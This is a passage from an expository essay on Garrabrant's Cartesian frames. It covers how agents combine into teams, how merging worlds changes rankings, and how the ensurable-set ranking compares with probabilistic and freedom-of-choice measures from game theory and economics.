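| **n** | ns | ur | nr |

Suppose both agents pick u. The outcome must be in both of the top rows, so it is ur or us. If it is ur, the rain agent would get nr by switching to n, according to its columns, and the sun agent's choice makes no difference, according to its columns. If it is us, the roles are reversed. Only two tables are possible, one for rain and one for sun, so the tensor is C₂ again. *cartesian frames definitions* lists such a split, in which each agent is powerless outside its own part of the worlds, as one definition of what an agent can observe.

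By picking u, the rain agent can ensure {ur, us, ns} and the sun agent can ensure {ur, us, nr}. As a team they can ensure the overlap {ur, us}, in which they always have an umbrella. This is a general rule:

If C's agent can ensure S and D's agent can ensure U, their team can ensure S ∩ U.

To prove it, let a guarantee S and let b guarantee U. In any state (g, h) of the team, the outcome of (a, b) is a·h(b), which is in S. It is also b⋆g(a), which is in U.

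If S and U have no world in common, the team can ensure the empty set, which means it has no environment states. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* proves this for two agents who control the same set. One could ensure that set while the other prevents it, so no outcome is consistent with both. So if an agent controls anything, its team with a copy of itself has no environment states. The post concludes that the tensor is for agents that don't overlap.

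### Equal ranks, unequal teams

The overlap rule gives only a lower limit on what a team can ensure. A team can do better, and how much better isn't determined by its members' ranks. Here is a frame over three worlds:

| G | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₀** | x | y | z |
| **a₁** | y | x | z |

We can read G as Matching Pennies with a third state, in which the other player refuses to play. Both of G's row sets are W = {x, y, z}, so its agent ties with the bystander of 1_W. We now give each of them the same teammate, the agent of 1_{x,z}, who has one option and a guarantee that the outcome won't be y.

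- **G ⊗ 1_{x,z}.** Since the teammate has one option, a state of the team is a list of two worlds, one for a₀ and one for a₁. The list must be a column of G, so it is (x, y), (y, x) or (z, z). Both entries must also be x or z, which leaves only (z, z). The team has two options and one environment state, and the outcome is always z.
- **1_W ⊗ 1_{x,z}.** There is only one pair of options, so a state is a single world. It must be in W and also be x or z. The team has one option and two environment states, which lead to x and z.

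The first team can ensure {z}, but the second can ensure only {x, z}. In G, one of the agent's two options would lead to y if the other player agreed to play. The teammate's promise has to hold whichever option the agent picks, so the other player must have refused. The bystander has only one option, so the promise rules out only y.

The difference arises because, in every state of G, either one of a₀ and a₁ yields x and the other yields y, or both yield z. Ensurable sets don't record this joint guarantee, but the teammate's promise turns it into a single guarantee.

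Copying is preserved when both agents gain the same teammate. Suppose (g, h) is a morphism from C to D, and K is any teammate. The team D ⊗ K can copy C ⊗ K by replacing each option (a, k) with (g(a), k). Each state of D ⊗ K is a table of worlds, and we build a new table from it by using its entry at (g(a), k) as the entry at (a, k). For fixed k, the new entries are g(a)⋆f = a·h(f) for some f, so they form a column of C. For fixed a, they still form a column of K. The new table is therefore a state of C ⊗ K.

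Teams can in fact detect every failure of copying. For frames C and D with at least one option and one environment state each,

D's agent can copy C's exactly when Ensure(C ⊗ K) ⊆ Ensure(D ⊗ K) for every frame K.

For the other direction, let K be D\*, the frame of D's environment. The environment states of C ⊗ D\* are the morphisms from C to D. If there are none, the team C ⊗ D\* has options but no environment states, so it can ensure ∅. The team D ⊗ D\* can't ensure ∅, because the identity morphism of D is one of its environment states. The inclusion therefore fails for K = D\*.

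To compare the player in Matching Pennies with the bystander, we give each a teammate who decides whether the coins match. The teammate can join the bystander, who can't affect the result, but can't form a consistent team with the player, because turning over her coin would always reverse the result. This test depends on a team with no environment states, which we might prefer to exclude as a contradiction. G shows that equally ranked agents can also form unequal teams when both teams are consistent.

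### Merging worlds

We can describe the same situation in less detail by merging worlds. Let p be a function from W onto a smaller set V. If we replace every entry w of C's matrix with p(w), we get a frame p°(C) over V with the same options and environment states.

In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, someone chooses whether to ask for chocolate. She gets chocolate if she asks and there is some. Otherwise she gets an orange or an apple. Her row sets are {orange, apple, chocolate} if she asks and {orange, apple} if she doesn't. Her enjoyment is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. If we record only her enjoyment, the row sets become {2, 3} and {2}, and after we remove duplicates the matrix is the handshake frame.

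Merging never destroys an inclusion between ensurable sets. For any U ⊆ V,

U is ensurable in p°(C) exactly when {w : p(w) ∈ U} is ensurable in C,

because a row lies inside U after the merger exactly when it lay inside the corresponding set before. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* states this correspondence for both ensurable and controllable sets. If Ensure(C) ⊆ Ensure(D) and U is ensurable in p°(C), the corresponding set is ensurable in C and therefore in D, so U is ensurable in p°(D).

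However, a strict ranking may become a tie when we describe outcomes in less detail. Someone who is certain to get an apple ranks strictly above the person who may ask for chocolate, since only the first can ensure {apple}. If we record only enjoyment, both can ensure {2}, so they tie.

Merging can also create inclusions. The blind umbrella agent of C₁ and the agent of its dual, who picks the weather, are incomparable over the four worlds. Their order over two worlds depends on which two we keep:

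| What the worlds record | Row sets of C₁ | Row sets of the dual | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella or not | {umbrella}, {none} | {umbrella, none} | C₁ |
| rain or sun | {rain, sun} | {rain}, {sun} | the dual |
| whether the umbrella matches the weather | {match, mismatch} | {match, mismatch} | neither (a tie) |

In the last line, both frames have become Matching Pennies. So a modeller can rank either agent higher, or make them equal, by choosing which details to leave out when merging worlds, and the resulting ranking doesn't cover those details.

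We can recover the full ranking from two-world descriptions, each of which records only whether the outcome is in a given set S. D ranks at least as high as C over W exactly when it does so in every one of these descriptions, because if C's agent can ensure some S and D's agent can't, D doesn't rank at least as high as C in the description for that S. The frames Z and Y showed that copying doesn't have this property.

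We can also add detail to a description. If the environment decides all the new details, each world in a row set is replaced by all its detailed versions. Containment between row sets stays the same, so the ranking does too. The ranking may change if agents can influence the details.

An example from *Functors and Coarse Worlds* shows how leaving details out of the worlds can change the ranking. An AI has to say whether a number is prime. It can work out the answer, which makes it hot, or it can give a fixed answer and either stay cool or waste energy. A second AI with the same options, plus the ability to work out the answer without heating up, would rank strictly higher because it could ensure both an accurate answer and a cool machine. If the worlds leave out heat, the two AIs tie. The post uses the example to show that observation also depends on how the worlds are described. The first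 AI can observe whether the number is prime only if heat is left out. It then has every conditional policy, but when heat is included, it has no option that stays cool while saying "prime" for primes and "not prime" for other numbers.

### Merging before forming a team

Sums and products come out the same whether we merge the worlds before or after combining the agents. Tensors don't. In the voting example, let the worlds first record all three votes. Jack's and Kate's frames then have 256 candidate pairs of functions for the states of their team, but *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* shows that only two are morphisms, one for each way Luke can vote. If we now record only whether there is a party, the team's frame is:

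| | Luke votes against | Luke votes for |
|---|---|---|
| **Jack and Kate both vote for** | party | party |
| **one of them votes for** | no party | party |
| **both vote against** | no party | no party |

The team controls whether there is a party.

If we instead merge the worlds first, Jack's frame distinguishes only three cases, in which the party happens whatever his vote, doesn't happen whatever his vote, or depends on his vote. Kate's frame is the same. Their tensor has six environment states. In two of them, the party needs one or both of their votes, as in the table. In two others, Jack alone or Kate alone decides. In the last two, the party is certain to happen or certain not to, so the team can't ensure a party or prevent one.

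The same post describes a different voting system in which all six states can occur. After the vote, a coin toss decides whether the majority wins or a randomly selected voter becomes dictator, and if Luke is the dictator, Jack and Kate's votes don't matter. Jack's merged frames under the two systems are equivalent, and so are Kate's. So to find out what Jack and Kate can ensure together, we have to form the team while the worlds still record the votes, or know separately which of the six states are possible.

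## Does a higher rank mean a more capable agent?

The ensurable ranking can look like a ranking of capability, because Garrabrant suggests thinking of an agent in terms of the facts it can force to be true or false. Ben Pace, who helps to run the forum LessWrong, comes close to this reading in a review posted under *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. He credits the post with formalising what it is to have "more agency" or "less agency", measured by the question "what facts about the world can I force to be true?" He also applies the idea to his own life, saying that he limits his agency the more he describes the future as a list of things he can't change, and gains agency the more he treats constraints as things he could fight to change.

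Much of what we know about the ranking supports the idea that a higher rank means a more capable agent. Gaining an option never lowers an agent's rank, and neither does losing an environment state. An agent that can copy another never ranks below it. For any goal, a higher-ranked agent also does at least as well in the worst case, so rank is a good guide to which agent would do better against an opponent determined to stop it.

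But Pace adds that he has no agency over a fact if he can't imagine it being false, which is closer to control than to ensuring. A diner promised fish ranks strictly above one who will get either fish or soup, because only the first can ensure fish, but neither decides anything. Capability in the ordinary sense also depends on how likely an agent is to succeed and how good the results might be, and guarantees don't measure either of these.

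### One bad column in a hundred

Suppose an expert archer can either shoot or hold her fire. There are a hundred equally likely environment states, and her arrow hits the target in 99 of them. In the other state, a gust of wind makes it miss. A novice has the same two options but hits in only one state. Once we delete duplicate columns, both archers have this matrix:

| | good state | bad state |
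|---|---|---|
| **shoot** | hit | miss |
| **hold** | miss | miss |

This is the handshake frame, with a miss as the default outcome. Both archers can ensure a miss and neither can ensure a hit, so they tie with each other and with someone who has no bow. If we remove the gust of wind, the expert can ensure either outcome, which gives her the highest rank over two worlds that an agent facing at least one environment state can have. The gust would lower her rank just as much if its probability were one in a million.

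The archers' frames are biextensionally equivalent, so we can't distinguish the archers using any comparison that treats equivalent frames alike. To do that, we would have to attach probabilities to the columns before deleting duplicates. Letting the archers toss coins doesn't help, because the worst column can still occur.

*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* proposes one way to relax guarantees. It extends frames to several agents acting alongside an environment, and calls a set S "manageable" for an agent if the agent has an option that, in every environment state, puts the outcome in S with probability at least θ. The paper describes this as ensuring S on condition that the other agents behave in particular ways. It also defines a "viable" set as one that contains every world the agent will reach with probability above θ,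 so a viable set can leave out unlikely worlds.

If the expert archer's hundred columns represent ways another person might move the target, she can manage a hit at θ = 0.95 and the novice can't. If they represent states of the wind, the gust still prevents her from managing a hit, because the definition requires the probability of a hit to reach θ in every environment state. In an ordinary frame, the option and the environment state together determine the outcome, so the probability is always 0 or 1, and the manageable sets are the same as the ensurable sets for any θ above 0.

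A more direct approach is to assign probabilities to the environment states and ask whether some option leads to S with probability at least θ. This separates the archers, but it changes other parts of the theory. If θ is 1/2, a bystander watching a fair coin toss has only one option, yet he can "ensure" heads and can also "ensure" tails, so he would count as controlling the coin. A threshold above 1/2 avoids this, since no single option can give both S and its complement a probability above 1/2.

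When the lists depend on probabilities, an agent who can copy another may also lack something on the other's list. Suppose the student with a test tomorrow has a typical teacher and wakes up on time with probability 0.8, so that if she studies, she gets grade y with probability 0.8. A second student, who knows that her teacher is demanding, can copy the first and has more guarantees, but she can't get y at all. At θ = 0.8, {y} is therefore on the first student's list but not on the second's. A morphism preserves these probabilities if its translation of environment states also carries the probabilities of one frame over to the other, but Garrabrant's definition doesn't require that.

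Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities over environment states to future work. They expect that adding these probabilities would let the framework express claims such as "this agent chooses the action that maximises expected utility".

*Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel 2020) ranks game forms together with information about how people behave in them. It argues that a 50:50 lottery between an apple and a banana may not be as good as a 50:50 chance that a person will choose one or the other. A frame for the lottery has one row and a frame for the choice has two, so the ensurable ranking already puts the chooser strictly higher. The two would tie if we compared only the probabilities of the outcomes, so probabilities should be used in addition to the rows rather than in place of them.

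### Good outcomes that stay possible

The agent of 1_{x} ranks strictly above the agent of 1_{x,y}, even when y is the better world. Suppose x is worth 1 and y is worth 10. The first agent always gets 1 and the second gets either 1 or 10, so anyone with these preferences would rather be the second. The first ranks higher because the ranking has to hold for every utility function, including those on which y is far worse than x.

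The tie between the handshake frame H and 1_{x} raises a similar problem, because only H's agent has any chance of y.

In *A New Game Equivalence, its Logic and Algebra*, van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist (2018) propose a comparison that tracks such chances. It uses the exact row sets, which they call "basic powers" and Chen and colleagues call "actual powers".

Two games are "basic power equivalent" if each player has the same basic powers in both. In a frame, the agent's basic powers are its row sets, and the environment's are its column sets:

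| Frame | Agent can ensure | Agent's basic powers | Environment's basic powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1_{x} | {x}, {x, y} | {x} | {x} |
| H | {x}, {x, y} | {x}, {x, y} | {x}, {x, y} |
| 1_{x,y} | {x, y} | {x, y} | {x}, {y} |

The first two agents tie in the ensurable ranking, but their frames aren't basic power equivalent. For the agent of 1_{x}, {x, y} is only a weaker version of {x}, since y can't happen. The agent of H can leave both x and y possible by offering a handshake and letting the environment decide.

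In the logic that corresponds to this equivalence, a single formula can express that H's agent can ensure "x or y" while leaving y possible.

Van Benthem and colleagues also work out which combinations of basic powers can occur. Each player must have at least one basic power, each of one player's basic powers must share an outcome with each of the other's, and every outcome in one player's basic powers must also be in at least one of the other's. They prove that any two families of sets that meet these conditions are the row sets and column sets of some matrix.

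Basic power equivalence tests for sameness, so it doesn't tell us which of two different agents is more capable. We could turn it into a ranking by putting D at least as high as C when every row set of C is also a row set of D. H would then rank above 1_{x}, as we might hope, and 1_{x} would no longer rank above 1_{x,y}. But the umbrella agent who sees the weather would no longer rank above the same agent under threat from a meteor. The two have no row sets in common, because the meteor adds a world to every row.

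Basic powers also miss some differences in what agents can achieve. Van Benthem and colleagues give two matrices that have the same basic powers, although we can't turn one into the other by reordering and duplicating rows and columns. One is H with a duplicate column. We can read the other as a handshake in which both sides have to use the same hand:

| | left hand | right hand | refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
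| **offer left** | y | x | x |
| **offer right** | x | y | x |
| **withhold** | x | x | x |

Now suppose the environment can't refuse. H's agent can then ensure y by offering a handshake. The agent with two hands still can't, because it doesn't know which hand the environment will use. The two agents had the same basic powers when the environment could refuse, because basic powers don't record which outcomes occur together in a column. They also don't record how many columns lead to each outcome, so the expert archer and the novice have the same basic powers.

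### Ranking game forms by freedom of choice

Economists have approached the problem by asking how much freedom of choice a person has when outcomes also depend on other people. They use game forms with any number of players, and *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces* (Vannucci, 2024) shows how to translate these into the terms of the ensurable ranking. Its "α-effectiveness functor" lists the sets of outcomes that each coalition can enforce. For a single person, these are the ensurable sets of the frame in which everyone else is part of the environment. The list specifies "who can do what", in Vannucci's phrase, but leaves out how they can do it, which the original game form includes.

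Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, argues that giving other people more options can either reduce or increase a person's freedom. In one of his examples, a man enjoys walking in a forest until a new law allows his neighbours to hunt there. In another, a country that permitted only traditional medicine lets its doctors practise modern medicine too, so a patient may get better treatment. Both reforms add columns to the person's frame. If we also give each person the option of staying at home, the possible outcomes are:

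| Option | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| **walk in the forest** | pleasant walk | pleasant walk or shot |
| **stay at home (walker)** | quiet day | quiet day |
| **see a doctor** | slow recovery | slow or quick recovery |
| **stay at home (patient)** | no recovery | no recovery |

Bervoets proposes two criteria, both of which use the person's own preferences. Max compares the best outcome that can occur anywhere in each game form. MaxMin takes the worst outcome of each option and compares the best of these. Suppose the walker would rather have a quiet day than be shot but likes a pleasant walk most, and the patient wants to recover as quickly as possible. The reforms then have these effects:

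| Reform | Ensurable rank | Max | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| hunting | falls | unchanged | falls |
| modern medicine | falls | rises | unchanged |

Both reforms lower the person's position in the ensurable ranking. Before the reform, the patient could ensure a slow recovery, but now can ensure only a recovery, without control over which kind. That loss would matter to someone who distrusts modern medicine and prefers the slow recovery, but not to this patient.

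MaxMin is the best worst-case payoff for one particular person, so it can compare any two frames once we know what that person wants. The ensurable ranking leaves many pairs incomparable because it has to hold for every possible set of preferences.

Max counts good outcomes that remain possible. It satisfies an axiom Bervoets calls "weak positive interactions", under which giving other people more options never reduces a person's freedom. Under the ensurable ranking, by contrast, giving other people more options never raises the person's rank. Bervoets admits that the axiom is strong, because other people may use their freedom to do harm. Freedom of speech, for instance, allows both debate and insults.

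Neither Max nor MaxMin depends on how likely each outcome is. The expert archer and the novice tie under Max because both might hit the target, and under MaxMin because both might miss. Bervoets distinguishes "ex ante" freedom, which depends on the outcomes that are possible before we know other people's preferences, from "ex post" freedom, which depends on the outcomes that remain once we know them, such as the equilibria of the resulting game. Max and MaxMin both measure ex ante freedom.

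*An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting* (Bervoets, 2009) counts outcomes instead of using preferences. The CardMin criterion compares the sizes of the smallest row sets, and CardMax compares the sizes of the largest. A smaller number is better under both, because the person can predict more about what will happen. In the paper's example, one strategy has the row set {w, x, y, z} and the other has {v, w, z}, so CardMin is 3 and CardMax is 4.

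For finite frames, CardMin never reverses the ensurable ranking. If D ranks at least as high as C, the smallest row set of C contains a row set of D, so D's smallest row set can't be larger. CardMax can reverse the ranking because adding an option with many possible outcomes makes its value worse, even if the agent never has to take that option.

CardMin makes all finite frames comparable by ignoring which worlds are in the row sets. The guest with a promise of fish ties with the guest who may choose soup or salad, since each has a row set with only one world. Bervoets's *Freedom of Choice as Control over Outcomes* presents CardMin as a measure of the control a game form offers. Garrabrant's notion of control is different, because the guest with the promise controls nothing in Garrabrant's sense but gets the best possible score for a frame with environment states.

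*A new approach to procedural freedom in game forms* reduces a game form to two sets for each person: the outcomes they can actively determine and those they can actively exclude. If each outcome is a single world, these are the worlds w for which {w} is ensurable and those for which {w} is preventable. These two sets aren't enough to recover the ensurable ranking. The umbrella agent can exclude any one of the four worlds and can't determine any of them, whether or not it sees the weather, yet seeing the weather raises its rank.

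### Redrawing the boundary

All these comparisons start from a matrix, and the same person can be modeled by more than one. Suppose she is standing in front of a safe with a million possible combinations. If we treat the actual combination as fixed, the matrix has one column, and one of her million options opens the safe, so she can ensure that it opens. But *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* also allows the environment to represent the agent's uncertainty about the game it is playing. If we include a column for every combination the safe might have, she is playing the earlier game of guessing a number from 1 to a million, in which she ranks no higher than a bystander, even though neither she nor the safe has changed.

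We can also move the boundary through the agent itself. In his Alignment Newsletter summary of Garrabrant's posts, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah describes Alice deciding whether to cook or eat out. She must also choose a recipe if she cooks, or a restaurant if she eats out. Suppose she can make soup or stew, or go to a café or a pub. If all these choices are inside the agent, she has four options and the environment has one state, so she can ensure any of the four meals.

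Now we move the choice between cooking and eating out into the environment, which Garrabrant calls externalizing it. Alice's options become plans for both cases:

| | cook | eat out |
|---|---|---|
| **soup or café** | soup | café |
| **soup or pub** | soup | pub |
| **stew or café** | stew | café |
| **stew or pub** | stew | pub |

She can no longer ensure soup, only sets such as {soup, café}, so her rank is strictly lower. This frame describes the part of Alice that carries out a plan once she has chosen it, while the earlier frame describes Alice as a whole. Both are legitimate models of her on the same evening.

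Internalizing moves a choice the other way, from the environment into the agent. Shah points out that externalizing whether it is raining changes nothing, because the weather was already in the environment. If we then internalize it, we get an agent that controls the rain. For the umbrella agent who sees the weather, this leaves one environment state and, once duplicates are removed, four options, one for each of the four worlds. Its rank rises to the highest possible for an agent with at least one environment state, although nobody has gained power over the weather. When Pace treats a constraint as something he could fight to change, he also adds rows to his own matrix. He gains power only if those rows describe things he could really do.

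A frame doesn't even need to have a plausible agent. Shah deliberately chooses an unnatural example in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight and the ice sheets may or may not melt:

| | ice melts | ice stays |
|---|---|---|
| **trap sunlight** | hot | neutral |
| **don't trap it** | neutral | cool |

The atmosphere can ensure that the world is neutral or warmer. A climate scientist who can only watch has a single row listing all three outcomes, so she ranks strictly below the atmosphere. Few people would call the atmosphere more capable than the scientist, and Shah says we shouldn't model it as an agent. Comparing ranks makes sense only after we decide what counts as a choice and draw the boundary on the same principle for both agents.

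In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant wants a calculus of what an agent could do, to which we might later add utility functions and facts about its actual behaviour. He sets aside what the agent does or should do, and he doesn't claim that frames measure how well it will do. The frame with one column for the safe accurately describes what the woman could do, because one of the combinations she could enter opens the safe. The frame doesn't show whether she knows which one.
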